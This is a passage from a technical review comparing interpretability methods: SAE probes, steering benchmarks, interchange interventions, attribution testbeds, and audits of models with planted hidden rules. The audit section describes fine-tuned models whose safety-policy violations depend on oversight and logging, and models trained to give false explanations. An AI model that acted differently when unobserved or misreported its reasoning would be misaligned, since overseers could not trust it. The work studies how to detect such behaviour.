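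An earlier Anthropic study found a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset, which Kantamneni and colleagues suggest may be due to a weak baseline. In their tests, SAE probes that used only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Taking each latent's maximum over all tokens raised this to 19.6%, but the baselines still used only the last token. When the baselines could also combine information across tokens, the figure fell to 8.7%. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the same project, says this happened repeatedly: promising SAE results disappeared once the team found a strong baseline.

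### Detecting harmful intent

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar result on a safety task in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to recognise prompts from users who intend harm, including prompts with jailbreaks (text added to get around a model's refusals). They then tested the probes on different datasets with jailbreaks absent from the training data. They expected probes that used only a few latents to transfer best, because such probes have less capacity to learn accidental cues.

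Ordinary linear probes did better than SAE probes and were nearly perfect on both the original and the new data. Probes with five or more SAE latents nearly matched them on the original data but did worse on the new data, and the best single latent also did worse than the linear probes. Training the SAEs further on chat data narrowed the gap but did not close it. The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs, because the team had used them to find accidental formatting differences between harmful and harmless prompts, then removed those differences before the comparison. The linear probes might otherwise have relied on those differences.

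Samuel Marks, who helped develop SHIFT, objected that this experiment does not test whether SAEs represent concepts well. Even if an SAE decomposed activations perfectly, a classifier using only a few of its latents might not generalise better than one using the whole activation. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but that the gap was large enough to suggest the SAEs had not found the right concept. Smith and colleagues leave open whether Gemma has a single concept of harmful intent for an SAE to find. The experiment is therefore good evidence against using SAE probes for this task, but weaker evidence about whether SAEs recover the model's features.

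### Concept detection and steering

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) tested steering as well as detection. Steering means changing a model's internal activations so that its answers include a chosen concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The usual method is to add a multiple of a direction w to the activations, h′ = h + αw, where α sets the strength. The paper used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. The concepts came from Neuronpedia, a website with automatically written descriptions of SAE latents, so each concept had a latent that supposedly represented it.

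For detection, a method had to separate text containing the concept from other text, including passages that used a related word in a different sense. For steering, a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero. Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 3/(1/2 + 1 + 1) = 1.2.

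| Method | Detection, AUROC | Steering, 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen by labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one direction for both detection and steering. Difference in means subtracts the average activation on text without the concept from the average on text with it. These methods learned from up to 144 labelled examples per concept.

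Much of the SAEs' poor detection score came from choosing the wrong latent. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to choose a latent from the same SAE, the AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. They acknowledge that Neuronpedia's descriptions are often shallow and that this explains at least part of the low score. But a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914, so even these latents offered little advantage on this test.

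Latents chosen by labelled examples were better than the original SAE latents at detection but slightly worse at steering. The ranking reversed more clearly for the linear probe, which beat the original SAE latents at detection in all four layers and lost to them at steering in all four. Both tasks used the same models and concepts. A probe only has to separate two sets of examples, and the direction that separates them best may not be the one that makes the model generate text about the concept.

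### Interchange interventions in MIB

The second track of MIB tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular variable, whereas steering tests whether a direction can introduce a concept into the model's answers. Mueller and colleagues begin with a hypothesis about the steps of a task. For multiple-choice science questions, they hypothesize that the model works out the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter there.

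An interchange intervention tests this by copying part of the model's activations from one prompt to another. Suppose the right answer to the first question is its third option, C. The activations copied into it come from a second question, whose options are labelled Q, R, S and T and whose right answer is R. If the copied part holds the answer's position, the model should now answer the first question with B, the letter of its second option. If it holds the answer letter, the model should answer R. The score is the percentage of swaps that produce the predicted output.

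Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which directions to copy. If h₁ and h₂ are the activations on the two prompts and r₁ to r_k are perpendicular directions of unit length, the swap gives

h′ = h₁ + Σ rᵢ (rᵢ · (h₂ − h₁))

DAS starts with random directions and trains them so that the swaps produce the predicted outputs as often as possible. For example, with one direction r = (0.6, 0.8), h₁ = (3, 1) and h₂ = (1, 5), the difference h₂ − h₁ is (−2, 4), and its dot product with r is 2. The swap therefore adds 2r to h₁, giving (4.2, 2.6), which has the same component along r as h₂ and the same perpendicular component as h₁. Copying individual dimensions, or neurons, from h₂ into h₁ could give only (1, 1), (3, 5) or (1, 5).

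The other methods choose from a fixed set of features. Mueller and colleagues trained masks to select neurons, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) or SAE latents. They also tried copying the whole activation vector. The table shows results for ARC (Easy), the easier set of science questions, on Gemma 2 2B.

| Method | Answer letter, average | Answer letter, best layer | Answer position, average | Answer position, best layer |
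|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 88 | 94 | 76 | 88 |
| Masked neurons | 82 | 99 | 63 | 80 |
| Masked principal components | 78 | 98 | 64 | 81 |
| Masked SAE latents | 70 | 89 | 54 | 70 |
| Whole vector | 63 | 100 | 43 | 74 |

The ranking depends partly on whether methods are scored by their average over layers or by their best layer. For the answer letter, copying the whole vector is worst on average but perfect in the best layer. In that layer, the activations that determine the output apparently contain the answer and little else that matters, so copying all of them works. The perfect score doesn't show which part of the vector holds the answer. SAE latents do badly on both measures, and in the best layer they come last for both variables.

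Comparing SAE latents with neurons is fairer than comparing either with DAS, because the masks for latents and neurons were trained with the same information. MIB allows 16 such comparisons across four tasks and two models, and SAE latents had the lower average in all 16. In the best layer, they scored higher in three, each by one point. SAE latents may do worse because SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly, and copying latents cannot transfer information that the SAE failed to capture.

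A low score can also mean that the hypothesis is wrong. For two-digit addition, Mueller and colleagues looked for a variable that records whether to carry a one. Every method scored near chance on Gemma, and the researchers suggest that the model may not have such a variable.

### Whether the order of SAE designs also changes

These losses to simple baselines do not show that SAEBench ranks SAEs incorrectly. Suppose that a Matryoshka SAE scores 0.80 on a practical task, a BatchTopK SAE 0.75 and a linear probe 0.95. A benchmark that puts Matryoshka ahead of BatchTopK ranks the two SAEs correctly, even though the probe is the better choice for a practitioner. The ranking would reverse only if BatchTopK beat Matryoshka on the practical task by more than noise.

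Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs on their classification tasks, using SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues had trained on Gemma 2 2B. Newer designs, of which Matryoshka was the latest, did slightly better on average, but the trend was not statistically significant and the designs' scores varied widely. The results showed no sign of a reversal, but they did not firmly support the SAEBench order. The project's *Takeaways* post warns that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on practical tasks.

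*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct study of steering. It trained 90 SAEs, covering five designs and six levels of sparsity on each of three language models, and compared each SAE's automated interpretation score from SAEBench with its steering score from AxBench. Kendall's rank correlation between the two scores was 0.30, with a 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.42. This correlation is the share of pairs of SAEs that both scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders, so the order matched for about 65% of pairs.

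The other 35% are not necessarily reversals. Wang and colleagues do not report how much a single design's scores vary between training runs, and the average steering scores were only 0.13 to 0.17 out of 2, which leaves little room for real differences. The correlation also fell as SAEs became less sparse, from 0.54 at an L0 of about 50 to −0.22 at about 520, although −0.22 is within the range expected by chance. Each sparsity group combined five designs with three language models, so even these correlations don't isolate the effect of design. Wang and colleagues did not include Matryoshka SAEs, SAEBench's leading design, so their results can't show whether it steers well.

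They also report that the correlation vanishes after they select the latents that steer best. But the second correlation, −0.07, is between interpretability and the percentage improvement from selection, not the final steering score. If selection raises one SAE from 0.20 to 0.40 and another from 0.10 to 0.20, both improve by 100%, but the first still steers better. Interpretability could therefore still predict which SAE steers better after selection.

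### Choosing latents that affect the output

The choice of latent makes a large difference to steering. A latent's description usually comes from the text that activates it, but steering depends on what the latent makes the model say. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found that latents are rarely good at both detecting a concept and steering the model toward it. One latent that fired on the word "primary" had almost no useful effect at moderate steering strength and made the model repeat "school" at high strength. Another made the model write fluently about hair, although the text that activated it did not match the words it promoted. This helps explain why choosing latents by how well they detect a concept did not improve steering in AxBench.

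Arad and colleagues measure a latent's effect with an output score. They find the 20 tokens that its direction most favours, strengthen the latent while the model reads the neutral phrase "In my experience," and take the highest-ranked of those tokens. If that token has probability p and rank r in a vocabulary of V tokens, the output score is the increase in (1 − r/V)p. The table shows their results on AxBench's concepts for Gemma 2 9B, alongside Wu and colleagues' original scores.

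| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

With selected latents, SAEs score higher than ReFT-r1 in layer 31 and come close to LoRA in layer 20, but prompting still scores about twice as high. In layer 31, three-quarters of the improvement over the original result appeared before Arad and colleagues removed any latents, so selection explains only part of the gain.

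Selection may also change which concepts the score covers. Each AxBench concept comes from one latent. If removing a latent also removes its concept from the average, the selected SAEs are scored only on the concepts they handle well, while the baselines are still scored on all 500. This effect could be large. In a related test on latents from every layer, a threshold of just 0.01 removed about 60% of them.

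Wang and colleagues improved on the output score by choosing the latents that most change the model's confidence in its next token. Average steering scores rose from 0.233 to 0.328 on Gemma 2 2B, from 0.292 to 0.399 on Qwen 2.5 3B, and from 0.255 to 0.289 on Gemma 2 9B. These gains of 41%, 37% and 13% are all smaller than the 52.5% average improvement they report. They also tried several groups of latents for each SAE and kept the group that steered best, which could make the scores higher than they would be on new concepts.

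Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the latents' descriptions instead. They matched latents to the tags that people put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches that passed a very low output-score threshold. On Gemma 2 9B, several sets of these latents steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. The output score contributed only modestly, so most of the improvement seems to have come from better descriptions. However, they did not run LoRA on the new concepts, which were probably easier, since prompting also scored higher on them than on Neuronpedia's concepts. Prompting still beat the SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen consider prompting hard to match because developers train these models to follow instructions, and they describe steering with latents as "controlled damage" to the model.

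Researchers are still looking for better ways to choose which SAE latents to use for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that choosing the latents most correlated with a behaviour is not the best option, and that latents pointing in a similar direction to a linear probe tend to steer about equally well.

### Discovering unknown concepts

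Another reply to the negative results is that they come from testing SAEs on the wrong kind of task. *Position* (2025) separates tasks that start from a known concept, such as detection and steering, from tasks that aim to find concepts nobody has named. Unlike a linear probe, an SAE doesn't need labelled examples of a concept, so it could reveal an unexpected cue that biases a model, or a feature of medical records that predicts patients' health. The distinction fits the evidence, since every comparison in AxBench, MIB and the probing studies begins with a concept the researchers chose.

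Simple baselines can also be used for discovery, though. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that an SAE latent that separated the two classes well fired mainly on punctuation. This led them to discover that the AI text more often ended with a full stop, an accidental cue. They later found that an ordinary logistic regression, applied to 2.8 million tokens of other text, also responded most strongly to punctuation. SAEs still have some practical advantages. They split a cue into several latents that researchers can inspect separately, and many latents already have public descriptions.

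A second example is a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent's predictions often differed from the labels, and many of the sentences where they differed turned out to be wrongly labelled. Logistic regression also revealed the labelling errors. On sentences where the judgement of a panel of three language models contradicted the original label, the single latent was more accurate than logistic regression. This advantage is less impressive than it sounds because, with only two possible labels, any classifier that follows the original labels less closely will score higher on the mislabelled sentences. All the classifiers were about equally accurate on the full test set, so the latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences.

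Marks sees most of the value of interpretability in a third kind of task, where researchers know which concept they want to remove but have no labelled data that isolates it. SHIFT performs such a task when it removes gender from a profession classifier. But deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well, and Marks accepts this as a reason to be less confident that SHIFT will succeed on harder cases.

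Google DeepMind's team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority because of its results. Smith and colleagues still expected SAEs to be useful for investigating unexplained model behaviour and for finding faults in datasets, as SAEs had done in the harmful-intent project. They recommended that future SAE work focus less on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction and more on the flaws that limit SAEs in practical tasks.

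## Input attribution methods on data with planted answers and on real models

Input attribution methods score words or pixels instead of a model's internal parts. Most tests of them use image classifiers, small recurrent networks or graph networks, and the rankings in those tests depend heavily on what researchers accept as the correct answer. On one set of graph tasks, replacing one plausible answer with another reversed the order of two methods in seven of nine cases. Nobody appears to have ranked these methods on both transformers with a known algorithm and current language models.

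### Four formulas that disagree

Each formula compares an input x with a baseline b, which stands for missing information (a black image, for example). The model's output is f, and i is one of the D features of the input.

| Method | Score of feature i |
|---|---|
| Gradient times input | (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ, with the slope taken at x |
| Integrated gradients (IG) | (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ dα, with the slope taken at b + α(x − b) |
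| Occlusion | f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by bᵢ) |
| Shapley value | Σ [s!(D − s − 1)!/D!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] |

Gradient times input usually sets the baseline b to zero, hence its name. IG averages the slope along the path from the baseline to the input, and EAP-IG applies the same averaging to connections inside a model. In the Shapley formula, the sum runs over every set S of other features, s is the size of S, and v(S) is the output when the features outside S take their baseline values. The result is feature i's average contribution over all possible orders of restoring the features. The number of sets doubles with each added feature, so tools such as SHAP estimate this average rather than compute it exactly.

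Take f = x₁x₂² + 0.6x₃, with all three features equal to 1 and a baseline of zero.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| IG | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The third feature comes last under gradient times input and occlusion, second under IG and first under Shapley values. Each ranking is correct for the quantity its method computes. Occlusion gives x₁ and x₂ each full credit for their product, because removing either one eliminates it, while the Shapley value splits the credit between them. Even when the function is fully known, a testbed's designer has to decide which of these quantities is the right answer.

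### Networks with hand-written weights

One way to know what a network does is to write its weights by hand. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, did this for LSTMs, recurrent networks that read one symbol at a time and carry a memory forward. One task was to decide whether a string contains any of four ordered pairs of symbols, such as a followed later by b. Hao built one network that counts symbols and completed pairs, and another that simulates a finite-state automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads. Both classify every string correctly.

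Hao compared the methods by removing the highest-scoring symbol from a string, recomputing the scores, and repeating until no pair remained. The table gives the average percentage of the string removed, so lower is better. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs.

| Method | Counting network | Automaton network |
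|---|---|---|
| IG | 47.5 | 94.9 |
| Occlusion | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| LRP | 64.3 | 96.0 |
| Gradient times input | 65.7 | 96.0 |
| Plain gradient | 97.8 | 96.0 |
| Random order | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| Best possible | 42.7 | 42.7 |

The two networks give identical answers, but IG beats occlusion by 14 points on the first and loses by 42 on the second. If the published standard deviations, at most 12.2 for these two methods, describe the spread over the 100 test strings, each average is uncertain by about one point, which is far too little to explain the reversal.

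The networks give the same outputs on strings, but integrated gradients (IG) also evaluates them on inputs scaled partway to zero, which aren't strings, and there their outputs may differ. Occlusion does well on the automaton network partly by accident. Replacing a symbol with zeros resets the automaton to its starting state, so the symbol's score depends on whether the symbols after it would get a different answer from the full string. In "aacb", occlusion therefore highlights the c, which is irrelevant.

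A different method, LRP, did best on a third network, which finds the bracket that should close next. LRP picked out the matching bracket, while the gradient-based methods returned zero everywhere because the network's units were saturated. Hao points out that in practice nobody knows which kind of computation a trained network has learned, so nobody knows which of these results applies to it.

### Planted objects and known distributions

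A second approach trains the network normally but controls the data. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into photographs of scenes. They trained one classifier to label the object and another to label the scene. A good method should assign the object's pixels much more importance for the first classifier than for the second.

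TCAV led on this contrast, with Grad-CAM just behind. TCAV measures how sensitive the output is to a concept learned from example images, so it does not score pixels. Grad-CAM uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to produce a coarse map of the image. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, beat the plain gradient. Yang and Kim then measured how often each method gave the pasted object less weight than the more useful scenery behind it. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient led on this metric, so the plain gradient now ranked above SmoothGrad. Yang and Kim conclude that the choice of method should depend on which metric matters for the application.

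Researchers know the full distribution of the features in synthetic data, so they can calculate exact Shapley values. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021), which presents the XAI-Bench collection, does this for models trained on generated tables of numbers. SHAPR, a version of SHAP that allows for correlated features, matched the exact values best, with a correlation of 0.93 on one dataset against 0.81 for SHAP.

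The "true" Shapley value depends on how one fills in missing features. Suppose a loan model uses income and ignores spending, but the two always move together. Income gets all the credit if its replacement value is chosen without regard to spending, but the two features share the credit equally if the replacement is inferred from the applicant's spending. Liu and colleagues recommend ignoring the other features when explaining a model's decision and using them when learning about the data. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) uses a simpler standard for one of its synthetic datasets, which is the weights of the formula that generated the labels. The network under test reached 92.1% accuracy on that dataset, so it had learned something close to the formula, but not necessarily the same weights.

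### When the model ignores the planted feature

A network may learn something quite different from the formula used to generate its data. Lukas Faber and colleagues raised this objection for graph networks in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021). Researchers often test explanations of these networks by attaching a small pattern of nodes, or motif, to a larger random graph. The motif determines the label, so a method scores well if it highlights the motif. But the network may reach the right label in another way, and an attribution that correctly shows this would count as an error.

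*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) lists the pitfalls that Faber and colleagues identified. A network can treat one class as the default and use only evidence of the other. It may need only part of a motif. A trivial rule, such as highlighting the nearest nodes, may also match the planted answer without reflecting what the network does. *DT+GNN* (2022) provides a clear case of the first pitfall, using a graph network that people can read as decision trees. The network had to distinguish graphs containing a "house" motif from graphs containing a cycle. It learned to detect houses and classified everything else as a cycle. A method that highlights the cycle gets a perfect score on a cycle graph, although the network does not detect cycles. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) illustrates the second pitfall with a house motif whose square or triangle predicts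 the label about as well as the whole house.

Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, measured how this affects scores. They trained three kinds of graph network on four motif tasks, and every network reached 100% accuracy. In three of the tasks, however, a network could also separate the classes perfectly by the average number of connections per node. In GridHouse, this average was at most 2.30 in one class and at least 2.34 in the other. Fontanesi et al. therefore computed two AUROC scores for each method, first against the planted motif and then against the nodes with more than three connections. CAM, the other method in the table, adds up each node's contribution to the output.

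| Task and network | IG, motif | CAM, motif | IG, connected nodes | CAM, connected nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA2Motif, GIN | 1.000 | 0.911 | 0.412 | 0.812 |
| BA2grid, GC | 0.904 | 1.000 | 0.952 | 0.731 |
| GridHouse, GC | 0.823 | 0.953 | 1.000 | 0.900 |
| GridHouse, GESN | 0.777 | 0.696 | 0.987 | 1.000 |

The order of IG and CAM flips in seven of the nine combinations of three tasks and three networks. In the other two, both methods score 1.0 against the connected nodes. The study has no error bars, and in two of the seven flips, including the one in the bottom row, the methods differ by about 0.01 on the second answer. The gaps in the other five flips are large.

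Fontanesi and colleagues conclude that GESN, a recurrent network with mostly untrained weights, used the number of connections, while GIN and GC used the motifs. If so, scoring against the planted answer understates both methods on GESN and wrongly puts IG ahead on GridHouse. Their argument is somewhat circular because they infer each network's rule from the scores of the methods under test. They also suspect that gradients favour highly connected nodes whatever the network does. A more direct test would be to add connections far from the motif and check whether the prediction changes.

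*Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) proposes a check that does not require a second set of known answers. If the nodes a method highlights preserve the network's output but do not match the planted motif, the network has probably learned something other than the motif. This check also has limits. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* finds that graph networks designed to explain themselves can be accurate while giving explanations unrelated to how they infer the label, and that most faithfulness metrics can miss this.

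### Forcing the model to use the planted feature

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, ruled out most other rules a network could use to classify their images. They took photographs of two bird species and reassigned the labels at random, so the birds carried no information about the label. They altered the images in one class, for instance by adding a watermark or blurring a region. Without access to the alteration, a network's expected accuracy is only 50%, so a network that reaches 95% must be relying on it. The correct region for an attribution covers every place where an alteration could appear, because a network may also use the absence of a watermark as evidence.

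Seventy of their 100 networks exceeded 95% accuracy. Five methods, including Grad-CAM and SHAP, were tested on these networks. SHAP did best, but it placed only 69% of its attribution in a region that covered 40% of the image on average. Results varied with the type of alteration. Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on beer reviews, where only the articles ("a" or "the") revealed the label. Researchers sometimes read attention weights as attributions, but articles received 8.6% of the total attention weight and made up 7.9% of the words. Models that first select a few words and then classify from those alone did much better, and in the simplest test most picked the articles almost perfectly.

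If each original label is kept with probability r instead of being fully random, the network can use both the bird and the alteration. Zhou and colleagues then use accuracy to calculate a Shapley value for each of the two groups of features. At r = 0.8, a perfect classifier has 50% accuracy with neither group, 100% with the alteration and at most 80% with the bird alone. The alteration's value is at least ½[(100 − 50) + (100 − 80)] = 35 points and the bird's is at most 15, so the alteration should receive at least 70% of the attribution. Many of the attributions fell outside the permitted range.

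Zhou and colleagues criticise Yang and Kim's dataset because a scene classifier could always ignore the pasted object and rely on the background. That is possible in principle, but Yang and Kim had tested for it. When dogs appeared only in bamboo forests, removing the dog reduced accuracy on that class from 97% to 78%, so the network was using the dog at least in part. A similar check would take little effort for most planted datasets.

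### Deletion and retraining on real models

Real images have no planted answer, so researchers usually delete the pixels that a method scores highest and measure how far accuracy falls. But a photograph with thousands of grey pixels is unlike anything in the training data, so the network may fail because the image is strange. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs at random, a standard classifier's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new classifier trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.5%, so most of the lost accuracy had come from the unfamiliar inputs rather than from missing information.

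The proposed remedy is ROAR (remove and retrain), which deletes each method's top-scoring pixels from the training and test images, trains new networks on the modified images and compares their accuracy. A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better method. The validation used artificial data with 16 features, 4 of them informative. When the uninformative features were removed first, accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it stayed level until the informative features began to be removed.

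On three image datasets, plain gradients, IG and guided backpropagation (which blocks negative gradients on the way back through the network) looked effective without retraining but did worse than deleting pixels at random once the models were retrained. SmoothGrad did no better than a single gradient estimate, and sometimes worse. Two similar methods did far better than random. One was VarGrad, which takes the variance of the noisy gradients, and the other was a version of SmoothGrad that squares each gradient before averaging.

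ROAR also has problems, because it tests a retrained network rather than the one that the attribution method explained. If two features carry the same information and the original network used only the first, the retrained network can use the second when the first is deleted. Its accuracy doesn't fall, so a correct attribution scores badly. Images contain a lot of this redundancy because neighbouring pixels resemble each other. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR persistently favours blurry attributions. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found the same pattern. Smoothing the maps from its own method was enough to bring their ROAR results level with those of the best-scoring methods.

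### Do planted and real tests agree?

Few studies run the same methods on both kinds of test, so most comparisons have to combine results from different teams. Grad-CAM did well in both settings. It was the best pixel-based method at telling Yang and Kim's two classifiers apart, and it was among the leaders when *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) applied ROAR to CIFAR-10 photographs. IG did poorly in that ROAR test and also tended to highlight irrelevant pasted objects. However, some of Grad-CAM's success under ROAR may come from the smoothness of its maps, because ROAR gives blurry maps better scores.

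The order of SmoothGrad and the plain gradient is less stable. SmoothGrad did better on Yang and Kim's contrast between classifiers, but worse on their comparison with the covered scenery and under ROAR. Since the two planted scores already disagree, the reversal need not come from the difference between planted and real images.

XAI-Bench allows a cleaner comparison of the scores because Liu and colleagues calculated both true Shapley values and ROAR for the same methods and data. Their second dataset imitates a real wine-quality dataset. They fitted the synthetic features to the correlations between the real features and took the labels from a model of the real wine data. Higher is better in every column.

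| Method | Artificial data, Shapley match | Artificial data, ROAR | Simulated wine, Shapley match | Simulated wine, ROAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPR | 0.930 | 0.465 | 0.945 | 0.549 |
| SHAP | 0.810 | 0.455 | 0.825 | 0.780 |
| LIME | 0.711 | 0.432 | 0.745 | 0.738 |
| MAPLE | 0.530 | 0.432 | 0.685 | 0.818 |
| L2X | −0.014 | 0.365 | −0.108 | 0.664 |
| breakDown | −0.127 | 0.329 | −0.064 | 0.625 |
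| Random | 0.004 | 0.380 | 0.004 | 0.698 |

On the artificial data, Shapley match and ROAR rank the six methods almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99 calculated from the table. On the simulated wine data, the correlation is −0.09. SHAPR accounts for most of the drop. It ranks first by Shapley match and last by ROAR, below even random scores. Without SHAPR, the correlation on the wine data is 0.60. The standard deviations of SHAPR's two wine scores over ten trials are about 0.03 or less, too small to explain its fall in rank. On the artificial data, the ROAR gaps among the top four methods are smaller than their standard deviations of about 0.05.

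Liu and colleagues warn that retraining can mislead when features are highly correlated, which may explain SHAPR's result on the wine data. But the artificial data also had correlated features, and SHAPR ranked first there on both scores. The explained model also changed, from a small neural network to a decision tree. The result doesn't show how the methods would rank against true Shapley values on the real wine data, because those values can't be calculated without knowing the data's distribution.

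*Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) scored explanation methods for graph networks both against planted motifs and by testing whether the highlighted part of a graph is necessary for the prediction and sufficient to produce it. The second kind of score needs no answer key. The two kinds ranked methods similarly on two synthetic datasets and one of molecules, as one would expect if the networks had learned to use the motifs. Tests of necessity still have to remove parts of the graph, though, and *Contrastive Graph Neural Network Explanation* (2020) cautions that removing a single node or edge can change a graph drastically, which brings back the problem of unfamiliar inputs.

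### Language models

The older methods are still used for language models. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) describes a tool that offers plain gradients, IG and occlusion. Newer methods try to fix particular weaknesses. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) uses ReAGent and HETA, among others, as baselines for a model that handles images and text. ReAGent replaces tokens with plausible alternatives instead of blanks, and HETA adds second-order terms to capture interactions between tokens. FlashTrace follows influence back through a model's intermediate reasoning.

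The choice of baseline is a particular problem for IG on text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that the model never learned to treat the usual baselines, a vector of zeros or the embedding of a padding token, as missing information. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) report that explanations of the same input can vary greatly, and they trace this to the methods' biases toward certain words and positions.

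None of this work ranks input attribution methods on language models with known answers. The closest recent comparison, by Arora and colleagues, covers attention heads and MLPs instead of input tokens. On subject–verb agreement, integrated gradients (IG) and gradient times input had nearly equal circuit scores (CPR). On four arithmetic tasks, IG scored between 0.91 and 1.20, while gradient times input scored 0.14 on each. It is unknown whether the same gap appears for input tokens.

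Compiled transformers such as those in TracrBench would be an obvious testbed for input attribution methods, but the experimenter would still have to decide which attribution is correct. In Tracr's fraction-of-x program, the input x, a, c, x gives 1/2 at the last position. Replacing "a" with another letter that isn't x leaves the output at 1/2, so "a" should score 0 by that test. Deleting "a" raises the output to 2/3, which implies a score of −1/6 instead.

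## Interpretability tools in audits of models with planted behaviours

In an audit experiment, researchers train a language model to follow a hidden rule or show a hidden behaviour. An investigator, usually an AI agent, then tries to find it, with or without a particular tool. The score is how often the investigator succeeds, so it depends on both what the tool detects and how well the investigator uses it. These experiments compare white-box tools, which read or change the model's activations, with black-box tools, which only send the model text and read its replies. How the researchers planted the behaviour strongly affects which kind does better.

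### Hidden decision rules

*Pando* consists of 720 fine-tuned copies of Gemma 2 2B, each of which answers yes or no according to its own randomly generated decision tree. Every input gives values for ten named fields, and the tree uses between one and four of them. The three scenarios are about buying a car, choosing a film, and breaking a safety policy. In the safety policy scenario, for example, the answer might depend on the level of oversight, whether logging is on, and the estimated risk.

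The models also differ in how they explain themselves. Some learned only to answer, some learned to add the true reasons, and some learned to add reasons from a false rule that shares no fields with the real one. This matters because a white-box tool looks more useful than it is if the investigator could have got the same information by asking. The researchers prove a limit on how much a tool can add to the accuracy of an ideal investigator:

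gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2)

Here, I is the information that the tool's output carries about the model's decision beyond what the examples, the explanation and the input provide. If the explanation gives the full rule, I is zero and no tool can help an ideal investigator. A real investigator can still benefit when I is zero, because a tool may reveal something the investigator overlooked in the examples.

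Each investigation starts with ten random inputs and the model's answers to them, plus the output of at most one tool on the same inputs. GPT-5.1 writes a rule, and GPT-4.1 uses it to predict the model's answers to 90 other inputs. The score is the percentage of answers predicted correctly. To get an explanation, the researchers begin the model's reply with its answer and the word "because", then let the model continue.

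Two of the white-box tools are input attribution methods that score each field. One uses plain gradients, and the other, RelP, replaces them with LRP's backward rules. The circuit tracer builds a graph of influences between SAE-like latents. The table gives average accuracy, with 90% intervals of about ±2 points in every row except the last, where they are narrower.

| Added to the ten examples | No explanation trained | True explanation | False explanation |
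|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| SAE latents | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Similarity to token embeddings | 74.6 | 73.5 | 75.1 |
| Circuit tracer | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Tree search, no language model | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |
| Nearest example, no language model | 65.1 | 64.7 | 66.0 |

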